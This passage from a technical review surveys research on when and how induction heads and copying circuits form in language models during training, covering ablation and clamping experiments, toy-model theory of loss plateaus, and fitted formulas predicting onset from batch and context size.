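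The rise is still steep when checkpoints are closer together. Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models on 1 billion tokens and saved 30 checkpoints of each, including one every 10 million tokens between 10 and 100 million. The models' scores stayed flat at first, rose abruptly and then levelled off. This is evidence for a short period of rapid learning, but not for a change at a single update.

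A model can also change internally while its score stays flat, as in accounts of "grokking", where slow internal progress comes before a jump in performance. Xu measured roughly how many independent directions the Pythia induction head's output varied in across inputs. This number rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, when the head still had no preference for the correct position. It also rises in heads that later do other jobs, so a rise alone can't predict that a head will learn to copy.

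### What changes after the onset

Long after induction heads form, many heads turn into *attention sinks*, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. In OLMo, 7% of heads were sinks at 117 billion tokens and 70% were at the next checkpoint, at 264 billion. OLMoE passed 50% at 419 billion. Xu concludes that sinks form 10 to 20 times later than the induction circuit, in a separate transition.

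The size of that gap depends on the milestones, because Xu uses three heads as the milestone for induction but half of all the heads in the model for sinks. If the sink milestone is lowered to 10% of heads, OLMoE reaches it at 41 billion tokens, only about twice its upper bound for induction. Pythia reaches 10% at the same checkpoint where its induction heads first meet their milestone, so the order is unknown. The delay is clearest in OLMo, which still had not reached 10% at 117 billion tokens.

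The induction circuit also changes during training. Xu retested every head at each checkpoint and compared the first set of heads that passed with the final set, measuring overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. In Pythia, five heads passed at 6 billion tokens and three at the end. Two heads were in both sets, so the overlap was 2/6, or 0.33. The overlap was also 0.33 in OLMo, where heads joined but none left, and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 with thresholds from 30 to 100.

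Xu switched off the heads that had dropped out to see whether they still mattered. The three Pythia heads had become attention sinks. Removing them at 6 billion tokens cut accuracy on the test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no meaningful difference. One OLMoE head's selectivity fell from 156 to 1, yet removing it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. It had begun attending to the earlier copy of the current token, which Xu considers another step in the same circuit. Final accuracy on this test was only 4% to 5%, so Xu compared each effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. The 3.1-point loss was far outside the range of those controls.

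Other studies have found such turnover in some models but not in others. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found a head that copied names from earlier in a sentence after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, though the model's performance on the task held up. The circuits they studied were generally more stable in larger models. But *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the induction heads of Pythia-14M, a very small model, kept their role throughout training.

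Comparisons like these need the same detection method at every checkpoint. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used two methods to find heads that retrieve a hidden passphrase from a long text. When both methods were applied to the same finished model, their lists of heads overlapped by only 47% in OLMo-2-7B and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B, so a change of method between checkpoints could easily be mistaken for a change in which heads retrieve.

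Turnover among the heads can also make the onset look later than it was. One of the three heads in Pythia 1B's final circuit did not pass Xu's threshold until 80 billion tokens into training. An investigator who picked that head from the finished model and traced it backwards would date the circuit's onset at more than ten times the correct token count. It is safer to test all the heads again at each checkpoint.

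## How to find the copying circuit and watch it form

Once researchers know roughly when copying begins during training, they can look for the attention heads that do it. Attention scores identify candidates, and disabling those heads shows whether the model depends on them. Neither step explains how the circuit forms, so researchers have also had to intervene in training, mostly in models with one or two layers.

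### Scoring heads and disabling them

The investigator runs repeated random sequences through the model and ranks every head by prefix-matching score, and separately by attention to the preceding token.

A third ranking should measure each head's effect on the output, since attention alone doesn't show that a head copies. Feucht and colleagues measured this effect by *patching*, or moving one component's output from one run of a model into another. In the first run, the prompt contained a random sequence and most of its repetition, so the model could find the next token by copying. In the second run, they replaced the first copy with unrelated tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then moved a single head's output from the first run to the second and recorded how much the probability of the right token rose, which gave the head's *token-copying score*. In Llama-2-7b, this score correlated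 at 0.63 with a version of the prefix-matching score, so the two rankings only partly match.

Next, the investigator disables the top-ranked heads in larger and larger groups, repeating the copying test each time. The simplest method is to set a head's output to zero, but later layers may then fail only because this can give them an input unlike any they received in training. Feucht and colleagues instead replaced each head's output with its average over 1,024 random documents. This removes the head's information about the current text but keeps its output at a typical level.

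Disabling any group of heads does some damage, so the fairest test compares the candidate heads with random groups of the same size from the same layers, as Xu did for Pythia and OLMo. The layers must match because some matter more than others to everything the model does. Suppose a model predicts 95% of repeated random tokens correctly, and disabling its top eight candidates cuts this to 10%. If disabling each of a hundred random groups leaves accuracy between 88% and 95%, the candidates have a special role in copying. If the random groups also cut it to about 10%, the model is just sensitive to losing any eight heads from those layers.

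The investigator then repeats the procedure at each checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues disabled heads more than 50,000 times across the training of their smaller models. In small models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for almost all the benefit of a longer context, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. They considered the evidence only suggestive for small models with MLP layers, and they did not run the test on their largest models because it would have taken too much compute.

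Oddly, disabling most of the *other* heads seemed to increase the benefit of context as Olsson and colleagues measured it. They subtract the loss on the 500th token from the loss on the 50th, so the result rises if damage hurts the earlier prediction more. If the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens go from 4.0 and 3.6 to 5.0 and 4.3, the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.7 even though both predictions got worse. They suggest that the context makes up for some of the damage. Accuracy on repeated random tokens is a safer measure here because it isn't a difference between two losses.

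### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

Some heads retrieve whole words by their meaning. To find them, Feucht and colleagues repeated the patching experiment with multi-token words, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from just before the word began and measured whether it raised the probability of the word's second token, because a head that carries only the next token should have little effect on the one after it.

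Feucht and colleagues call the heads that scored highest *concept induction heads*. These heads tended to attend to the end of the earlier word, where models usually store the meaning of the whole word. Token-level heads attended to the next token to copy. Few heads ranked near the top on both scores.

The researchers then disabled each type in turn and gave Llama-2-7b lists of ten words or random tokens to repeat, translate or otherwise transform.

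| Task | Top token-level heads disabled | Top concept-level heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Repeat English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

This is stronger evidence than disabling one type alone would give, because general damage should have harmed the same tasks in both cases. The results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but less clear for the token-level heads in Pythia-6.9b.

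Without their token-level heads, models paraphrase both prose and computer code. When asked to copy a short Python loop with 32 of these heads disabled, Llama-3-8b rewrote the loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to express the same operation.

Another experiment supports the idea that the concept-level heads carry meaning. Feucht and colleagues took the output of 80 of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the inserted output had changed the meaning of the answer but not its language.

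In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept-level heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so they may have developed from token-level heads. This pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. Anyone tracking a head through training should compute both its token-copying and concept-copying scores at each checkpoint, because a head that has moved from copying tokens to copying words might otherwise appear to have stopped copying.

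### What disabling a head in a finished model cannot show

If several heads do the same job, disabling one of them may not reveal that it is important. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) showed this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using two-layer attention-only transformers. Each input contained images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to output that character's label. They assigned labels at random for each input, so the model could answer only by looking back at the earlier pairs.

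At first the model split its guess between the two labels in the input, so it was right half the time. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. All eight heads in the second layer came to behave like induction heads to some degree. Disabling the strongest one lowered accuracy to about 98%, while disabling any other made almost no difference. Accuracy was also about 98% when the strongest head was the only one left working in the second layer. The other heads could almost fully replace it, so testing only by disabling heads one at a time would have greatly understated its ability. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend also testing each head with the others switched off.

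Neither test would have revealed the heads' role in learning. When the researchers trained new models with only one second-layer head active, each of the eight could learn the task, but more slowly than the full set. The extra heads had sped up learning even though the finished model barely needed them. In larger models, the heads in the circuit can also change during training, so some that first learned to copy may no longer take part.

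Researchers also can't tell from a finished model which part of the circuit delayed the start of copying, because by then every part is in place and breaking any essential one stops the copying. To find the cause of the delay, they have to change a part while the model is still learning.

### Giving a single layer the missing link

Olsson and colleagues made such a change to the architecture. In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at B's position contains no information about the A before it, so a query for A can't find it. The researchers let each head blend every key with the one before it, which they call a *smeared key*:

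new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The first position keeps its original key. The blending weight s lies between 0 and 1, and training sets it separately for each head. If s is 1, the head works normally. If s is 0, the key at B's position is the key for A, so a query for A matches there and the head can promote B without a previous-token head.

If the onset normally has to wait for a previous-token head, smearing the keys should bring it forward. One-layer models with smeared keys did develop the large benefit from context that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence that induction heads produce the benefit than their appearing at the same time, because the researchers made induction heads easier to form and the benefit changed as a result.

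The experiment measured the loss on later tokens, which is closely linked to copying at this stage of training but isn't a direct test of it. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions before and after the phase change on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Most of the changes were on repeated tokens. The model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

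Smeared keys had a smaller effect in larger models, and Olsson and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions about those models. The experiment shows that one missing part can delay the onset, but not the order in which the parts normally form.

### What models learn before they copy

Small models usually find an easier way to reduce their loss before they learn to copy. *Birth of a Transformer* used a task designed to separate knowledge of the training corpus from use of the context. Its sequences used the 65 characters in a collection of Shakespeare's writing. After most characters, the next one followed the usual probabilities for Shakespeare. But a few *trigger* characters were each followed by the same character throughout a sequence, and that character differed between sequences. For example, "a" might always be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "s" in another.

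Two-layer models predicted the character after a repeated trigger with at least 95% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model. They learned the corpus-wide pairs first and the induction circuit more slowly. This makes sense because predicting a common pair requires only the current character, while induction requires two layers to work together.

A model can also use statistics from the current context as a shortcut. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated each training sequence from a new *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. The probabilities differed between sequences, so the model had to estimate them from the context and could not rely on how often token pairs appeared across the corpus.

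Suppose the context is A B A A B A A B and the model must predict the next token. It can do so in three ways:

| Strategy | What the model uses | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | 50% |
| Single-token counts | A makes up five of the eight tokens | about 63% |
| Pair counts | A followed B both times | 75% |

The best estimate is (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 75%, which allows for the small sample, whereas the pair counts alone would give 100%.

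Two-layer transformers went through these strategies in order. They started with uniform predictions, soon came close to the single-token strategy, stayed there for a long time and then improved abruptly to the pair strategy. By that point, the two layers had formed an induction circuit that averages over all earlier matches. A transformer with three heads per layer went through an additional stage in which it learned to use the previous two tokens.

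The middle stage may slow learning. Edelman and colleagues trained other models on chains where token frequencies carried no information, which made the single-token strategy useless. These models learned the pair strategy much faster and without a long plateau, even when the researchers tested them on the original kind of sequence. But the chains had only two or three possible tokens, so this is weak evidence that a similar shortcut delays copying in language models.

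The three-layer model that Armeni and colleagues trained on Wikipedia may have stopped at a similar middle stage, since it predicted that nouns would repeat, but not in what order.

### The order in which the parts form

The circuit has to mark each position with the token before it, match the current token to those marks, and turn the retrieved token into a prediction. A finished model runs these steps in that order, but several small models learned them in the opposite order during training.

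Muşat and colleagues proved that the steps come in this order for a simplified two-layer transformer trained to find an item's label in a list of item-label pairs. They showed that training could change the model's weights in only 19 independent ways. In experiments, only three of these changes became large, one for each step. When they blocked the other 16, the circuit formed slightly sooner, so it did not need them to form.

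The text A B C D A shows why the last step can be learned first. Before training, attention is spread about evenly, so the second-layer head retrieves an average of the whole context. That average includes the right answer, B, so the model can reduce its loss a little by raising the probability of whatever the head retrieves, even though the head can't yet select B. This resembles the stage when Singh and colleagues' model guessed between the two labels present.

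Matching can develop next because untrained attention in the first layer already gives each position an average of itself and everything before it. In the sequence A B C D, A makes up 1/2 of that average at B's position, 1/3 at C's and 1/4 at D's. A query for A therefore matches B's position a little better than C's or D's, and training can strengthen the match.

The previous-token head forms last. Once the model can use the marks, making them sharper immediately improves its predictions, so this step is quick. Most of the wait is for matching to develop, and it grows with context length.

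*Birth of a Transformer* reports consistent results from a simplified two-layer model in which some matrices were left untrained for the first 300 updates. The model learned nothing about where to attend until it had learned to turn retrieved tokens into predictions. It could learn to make those predictions while attention was still spread evenly, but its accuracy remained poor. Learning matching before the previous-token head was easier than the reverse, though learning both together worked better still.

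The previous-token head also learned to attend to the previous token much sooner at early positions than at late ones. The model needs only one earlier example of each trigger to predict correctly, and the first example usually comes near the start of the sequence. A test that averages over all positions could therefore miss a head that already works at some of them.

Edelman and colleagues also found that the second layer learned first in a simplified model, but the evidence was less clear in a full transformer. Their calculations predicted that the first layer, while learning to attend one token back, would temporarily favour positions an odd number of tokens back, such as three or five. This unusual pattern appeared in their real transformers shortly before the abrupt improvement, which is some evidence that the simplified mathematics captures how these models learn.

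The order may be different in a large language model. A previous-token head is useful in these tasks mainly as part of the induction circuit, but in ordinary text, knowing the previous token also helps a model recognise common phrases and words split across several tokens, so these heads might form earlier.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh and colleagues (2024) used another method, which they call *clamping*, to find which part of the circuit causes the delay. They supplied some parts in perfect working order from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. If a part causes much of the delay, supplying it should make the model learn the rest faster or more smoothly.

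They used a model with one second-layer head, which still had a plateau followed by a sudden fall in loss.

| Parts supplied from the start | Parts the model had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 updates |
| Attention to the previous token only | Everything else | Similar to the full model |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching and copying to the output | Sharper fall, lasting about 75,000 updates |
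| Copying to the output | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 updates |
| Previous-token head and copying to the output | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying to the output | Smooth |

The model learned each of the last two parts fairly smoothly when the others were already working. The plateau appeared when it had to learn several at once, because each part gets only a weak training signal while the others still work poorly. So the onset can be sudden even if no single part forms suddenly.

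Attention to the previous token is the easiest part of the circuit to see, but supplying it alone changed little. The model also needed that token's contents in a form the next layer could read. A clear previous-token pattern at some checkpoint therefore doesn't show that the first half of the circuit is finished.

When Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters, the model took longer to learn matching but not copying to the output. Increasing the number of labels slowed the learning of copying instead of matching. Both changes delayed the full circuit. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

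Their results fit the order that Muşat and colleagues found. A model may have to learn the output step first, but that step isn't always easy. If a task has many possible outputs, a delay in learning this step also delays everything that depends on it.

Clamping is stronger evidence of cause than comparing checkpoints, because the researchers control which parts the model has. But a perfect part gives the model an artificial advantage, since in ordinary training the parts improve together and an imperfect version of one can help another. The times in the table therefore can't simply be added up to explain the full delay.

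### When the solution fades

In some small models, the ability to use the context disappears if training continues for long enough. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows this in 12-layer models trained on images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and a final image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the final image.

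Unlike in the 2024 task, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either find the label in the context or memorise it. To see which it was doing, the researchers gave the characters new labels, 0 and 1, assigned at random for each test input. Only a model that used the context could answer correctly.

Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the loss on the training task kept improving. An earlier study by Chan and colleagues used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 updates, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new runs continued for 50 million updates.

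Making the model deeper had no consistent effect on the decline, but several other changes did:

- With more kinds of characters, the ability faded more slowly.
- When some characters were moderately more common than others, the ability peaked much later and then faded slowly. When the imbalance was extreme, the models never learned to use the context.
- A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, at least at some strengths.

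The researchers also replaced the images with token vectors from LLaMA language models. Whenever the ability appeared in those runs, it faded sooner than it had with images. So the effect isn't specific to images, but the task was still classification with fixed labels.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced the decline in a two-layer model. They found that the model had memorised which label belonged to each character but could use that knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the context, so it hadn't switched to pure memorisation.

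One test swapped the two labels in the context, so a model that follows the context should give the swapped label, and one that relies on memory should give the label from training. Early on, the model mostly followed the context, but later it gave the memorised label every time.

The second-layer heads stayed much the same throughout this change, while the first-layer heads gradually switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The researchers confirmed this by combining parts from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, its behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through, the model's behaviour stopped changing.

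The two strategies therefore shared most of the second layer. Singh and colleagues found that the slower, memory-based strategy helped the context-based one emerge and later replaced it. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition *coopetition*.

The context-based strategy didn't fade when the researchers made the final image an exact match for an earlier one. In the standard task, the final image could be a different drawing of the same character. Verbatim retrieval is closer to the exact-match version, because the current token is identical to its earlier occurrence.

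### Whether language models lose the ability

By contrast, the evidence so far from language models suggests that the ability lasts. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the benefit of a longer context stayed constant after the phase change, and all but the two smallest Pythia models were still copying nouns almost perfectly at the end of training.

Newer models have trained for much longer, and at least one can still copy. Feucht and colleagues report that Llama-3-8b trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, thousands of times as many as Pythia models need before they start to copy, and that it still relied on token-level heads to repeat random tokens.

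The difference probably comes from what each kind of model can memorise. The two-layer classification experiment had 12,800 characters with 20 images each, and every training input used three images. The switch to memory was largely complete after about 20 million inputs, when the model had seen each image more than 200 times on average, always with the same label. A language model also sees common phrases many times, but it keeps seeing new names, numbers and combinations of words that soon recur in the same document. It can't predict these recurrences from memory, so training continues to reward copying.

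Under this explanation, copying could fade in a language model that trains for many passes over a small, fixed collection of text. The model could eventually memorise even the unusual names and numbers, and would then rely less on retrieving them from the context. The classification results are therefore a better guide to such a model than to one that trains mostly on new text.

Steady performance doesn't guarantee that the same heads are still doing the copying, so testing whether the circuit has lasted requires disabling those heads again at late checkpoints.

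## How to predict when copying will appear

The clamping experiments helped explain why copying is delayed, but not how long the delay will be in a new training run. Researchers have tried to predict its length by deriving it mathematically for a model simple enough to solve, and by training many small language models and fitting a formula to when copying appeared in each. Results from the two approaches seem to conflict on whether a longer context makes copying appear later or sooner. Results from studies of ordinary text also conflict on whether the delay depends on the number of updates or the number of tokens.

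### A model simple enough to solve

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which only one input token matters. Each input is a sequence of T random d-dimensional vectors, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last one. The model has a single attention layer. It learns an attention score for each position, which doesn't depend on the token there, and a matrix of output weights that it applies to the weighted average of the vectors. It therefore has to learn both to attend to the last position and to apply the correct transformation.

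All the scores start equal, so the useful token gets only 1/T of the attention. With T = 512, that is about 0.2%, and the rest goes to tokens that contain no information about the answer.

If the output weights start at zero and the input is long, two numbers are enough to describe the whole of training. The first, w, measures how far the output weights have moved towards the correct transformation. The second, Δa, is the useful token's attention score minus the score of any other token. Both start at zero. The useful token's share of the attention, α, depends only on Δa:

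α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa))

Training changes the two numbers at these rates:

rate of change of w = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

rate of change of Δa = α(1 − α) × [w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1))]

In the second equation, both terms in the brackets contain w, so attention can't improve while w is zero. If the output weights are all zero, the output is zero wherever the model attends. The rate of change in the first equation starts slightly above zero, at 1/(T√d), so the output weights have to move first, as they did in the small transformers that learned the output step before the matching step.

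Near the start of training, the equations simplify to:

rate of change of w ≈ (1 + Δa)/(T√d)

rate of change of Δa ≈ w/(T√d)

Each number now speeds up the growth of the other. Better output weights make it more worthwhile to attend to the useful token, and more attention gives the output weights a clearer signal. The solutions are w = sinh(t/(T√d)) and Δa = cosh(t/(T√d)) − 1, where t is training time. Both stay small until t is comparable to T√d and then grow exponentially. In this approximation, the time the loss takes to fall by a fraction ε is:

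escape time ≈ (T√d/2) × ln(2εT√d)

With T = 512 and d = 64, T√d is 512 × 8 = 4,096. One unit of time is about one update of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. After 4,096 units, the useful token still gets less than 0.5% of the attention. But the loss falls to a fifth of its starting value at about 5,600 units, according to the formula that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations, 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49. The fitted exponents are very close to the predicted 1 and ½.

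The escape-time formula predicts proportions better than actual times. It gives about 18,000 units for the same fall in loss, which is too high because the simplified equations leave out how quickly attention grows once it has started. A closer estimate keeps the exponential in α. While α is small, α is roughly e^Δa/T, so the two rates are e^Δa/(T√d) and we^Δa/(T√d). Dividing the second by the first and integrating gives Δa = w²/2. The time is then T√d multiplied by the area under the curve e^(−w²/2) from zero upwards, which is √(π/2), or about 1.25. This gives about 5,100 units, close to the simulations, and explains why the fitted law works without a logarithm.

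### How repetition shortens the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues added two kinds of repetition to the task. One is *in-context repetition*, where the useful token occurs B times in the same input. It therefore starts with B times as much attention, and the time scale falls to T√d/B.

With *cross-sample repetition*, the useful token is the same special vector in a fraction p of the inputs and random in the rest. The model learns the correct output for this vector sooner than for others. That gives it a reason to attend to the useful position, which then helps it learn the outputs for all the other vectors. The time scale becomes:

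T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

| Training data (T = 512, d = 64) | Calculation | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 512 × 8 | 4,096 |
| Useful token occurs four times in each input | 4,096 / 4 | 1,024 |
| Same useful token in 10% of inputs | 4,096 / √1.45 | about 3,400 |
| Same useful token in 50% of inputs | 4,096 / √16.25 | about 1,020 |

Repeating one vector in 10% of inputs saves little training time, because p²d is still less than 1. Repeating it in half of the inputs helps about as much as including it four times in every input. Models trained with this cross-sample repetition leave the plateau sooner, even when the test data contain no repetition, but they learn more slowly in the long run.

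### Testing the theory on transformers

The toy model's scores can't depend on the input's content, but a real attention head has to find the useful token by its content or position. Zucchet and colleagues therefore trained two-layer transformers on a version of the task in which the useful token carried a marker and its position varied. The plateau still ended abruptly, and its length was proportional to d^1.29 × (T/B)^0.80.

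Each effect went in the predicted direction, but the exponents depended on the details of training. In a one-layer transformer, the exponent for T was 1.07 with plain gradient descent and 0.57 with Adam. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight and is closer to what language model developers use. When the useful token stayed in one position throughout training, the exponent fell to about 0.3. None of these values can be applied directly to a language model.

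The same group then turned to associative recall, which needs an induction circuit. They trained four-layer transformers on this task and dated the onset by when accuracy reached 5%. The number of updates was proportional to:

(vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary therefore makes the wait about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it about 4.8 times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent for pairs is so high because the model must learn two attention patterns together, one in each half of the circuit, and each pattern is harder to find in a longer input. The 5% threshold may also raise the exponent. With 20 pairs or fewer, a model could reach the threshold by guessing among the values in the input, which would make short inputs look easier than they are.

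A proof supports the steep dependence on context length. Muşat and colleagues showed that the total time their simplified two-layer transformer takes to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

Repetition also sped up learning in associative recall. On test inputs without repetition, the ability emerged up to four times sooner with in-context repetition and up to twice as soon with cross-sample repetition. But too much repetition taught the models a shortcut. If the final key occurs several times in the input, its value is often the most frequent one, so a model can do well in training by choosing the most frequent value without matching any keys. This shortcut fails when each key appears only once. With a lot of repetition, training accuracy still rose early, but test accuracy suffered and in some runs began to recover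 only late in training.

The theory also implies that the loss stays high mainly because the model hasn't yet learned to attend to the right tokens. Two studies tested this by changing attention directly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that attention in a small transformer moved towards the right pattern before the loss fell, and that pushing it towards or away from that pattern changed the length of the plateau. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that pushing attention towards the right pattern let a transformer learn a synthetic task almost immediately.

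Baherwani and colleagues also tested Pythia models. They took the first checkpoint that solved a task and moved the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance with the rest of the earlier model unchanged, so that model could already use the right information if its attention was directed there. The experiment compares only neighbouring checkpoints, so it can't show what held the model back earlier in the plateau.

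### A formula for ordinary text

In ordinary text, nobody can say how many tokens matter for each prediction, so there is no obvious value to put into the toy model's equations. Aoyama and colleagues instead looked for a formula based on settings that developers choose before training. They trained GPT-2-type models with 50 million to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text, varying the number of sequences in each batch (B) and the context size in tokens (C). They dated each onset by the first bend in the curve of the best prefix-matching score. After adding six Pythia models, they had 35 onset dates, which they fitted with:

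updates to onset ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each update processes B × C tokens, so the same formula gives:

tokens to onset ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Aoyama and colleagues rounded both exponents to ½ in an earlier version of the paper, which had fewer results. Under that rule, the number of updates falls with the square root of B × C, while the number of tokens rises with it. Its predicted token counts had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed counts, compared with 0.986 for the later formula.

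If the batch is four times as large, the later formula predicts 40% fewer updates and 2.4 times as many tokens. The square-root rule predicts half as many updates and twice as many tokens.

For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, the later formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. That is close to the 1 billion tokens at which Armeni and colleagues saw noun copying begin to rise. Pythia models were among the 35 used to derive the formula, so this isn't an independent check.

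The average onsets in the six setups that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with different seeds allow another comparison:

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
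| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The predictions range from 37% too low to 34% too high. That is accurate enough to decide when to save checkpoints, but not to compare two similar models.

The correlation of 0.986 overstates the formula's precision. The predicted and observed token counts both include B × C, which varied several thousandfold between models, so even predicting the same number of updates for every model would produce a strong correlation. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. They did this five times, and the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

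The learning-rate schedule may also have affected the result. Every run lasted a billion tokens, and the learning rate rose during the first 1% of updates and then declined. This warm-up took almost 10,000 updates with batches of 16 sequences of 64 tokens, but only 19 with batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Some of the apparent effect of small batches and short contexts could therefore come from their longer warm-up. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to keep the number of warm-up updates fixed while changing B and C.

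The predicted onset also depends on how it is measured. When Aoyama and colleagues used accuracy on repeated random tokens instead of attention, the exponents for batch size and context size became 0.59 and 0.80. For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the accuracy-based formula gives an onset at about 9,200 updates, roughly three times as many as the attention-based formula.

### Why a longer context can have opposite effects

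A longer input delays the onset in associative recall, but in Aoyama and colleagues' formula a larger context reduces the number of updates before the onset. They suggest that, in ordinary text, a larger context helps the model learn to copy because each update covers more tokens and each sequence contains more repeated pairs of tokens. It also makes learning harder because the model has more places to search for the right one.

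The associative recall task mostly isolates the third effect. The model makes only one scored prediction per input, so extra pairs add distractors but no extra predictions to learn from. A language model, by contrast, predicts every token in its context, so doubling the context also doubles the number of predictions it can learn from.

If this explanation is right, the benefit should run out once extra tokens no longer improve each update much, and very large contexts should then delay copying. Aoyama and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in models with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, but they aren't sure that the reversal is real or that harder retrieval caused it. The formula is therefore risky for contexts much longer than those they tested.

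The two studies also seem to differ on repetition. Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context sizes fixed and changed the share of 64-token passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster after the onset, but they found no significant change in the onset itself. The rank correlation between repetition and the onset was −0.64, which points towards an earlier onset, as in the toy model. With only seven usable setups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. (How often pairs repeat, and how reliably, also affects whether induction heads form at all.)

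### Updates or tokens as the clock

If the wait depended only on how much text the model had read, a batch four times as large would cut the number of updates to a quarter. If it depended only on the number of updates, the larger batch would need four times as many tokens. The formulas of Aoyama and colleagues fall between these extremes:

| Rule, for a batch four times as large | Updates to onset | Tokens to onset |
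|---|---|---|
| Only tokens matter | × 0.25 | × 1 |
| Aoyama and colleagues, copying accuracy | × 0.44 | × 1.8 |
| Square-root rule | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| Aoyama and colleagues, attention | × 0.60 | × 2.4 |
| Observed change from batch size 128 to 512 | × 0.84 | × 3.4 |
| Only updates matter | × 1 | × 4 |

When the batch size rises from 128 to 512, the observed change is much closer to the last row than the formula predicts. Going from 16 to 128 had a far larger effect, cutting the number of updates by 70%. A single exponent averages over the two ranges, so it understates the effect of enlarging a small batch and overstates the effect of enlarging a big one. Aoyama and colleagues compare this to the *critical batch size*, beyond which adding more text to a batch barely improves the direction of each update.

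Earlier onset isn't always better. With the context size and the total amount of text fixed, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64. Larger batches made copying appear after fewer updates, but they also left the model with fewer updates overall, and the final loss was higher.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* that when copying appears depends only on the number of training updates. They trained 12-layer Llama-type models with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens, using a context size of 1,024. Each test input contained 50 different random sequences, averaging 18 tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model's answer counted as correct only if it copied the rest of that sequence.

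In a training run by Lv and colleagues, the loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at about 15 billion. They then halved and doubled the batch size, starting from the same initial weights. All three models developed basic copying after about 38,000 updates, although the model with the largest batch had by then read four times as much text as the one with the smallest. The surge came earlier with a higher learning rate, so neither the number of tokens nor the number of updates is enough on its own to predict when copying will appear.

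This result is compatible with the flattening that Aoyama and colleagues found. The standard batch was 64 sequences on each of eight processors, or 512 in total. If the other two sizes, 32 and 128, are also per processor, the totals ranged from 256 to 1,024, all beyond the point where the onset stopped changing much. Token counts are therefore a poor way to compare runs with large batches of different sizes. With small batches, neither token counts nor step counts work well alone.

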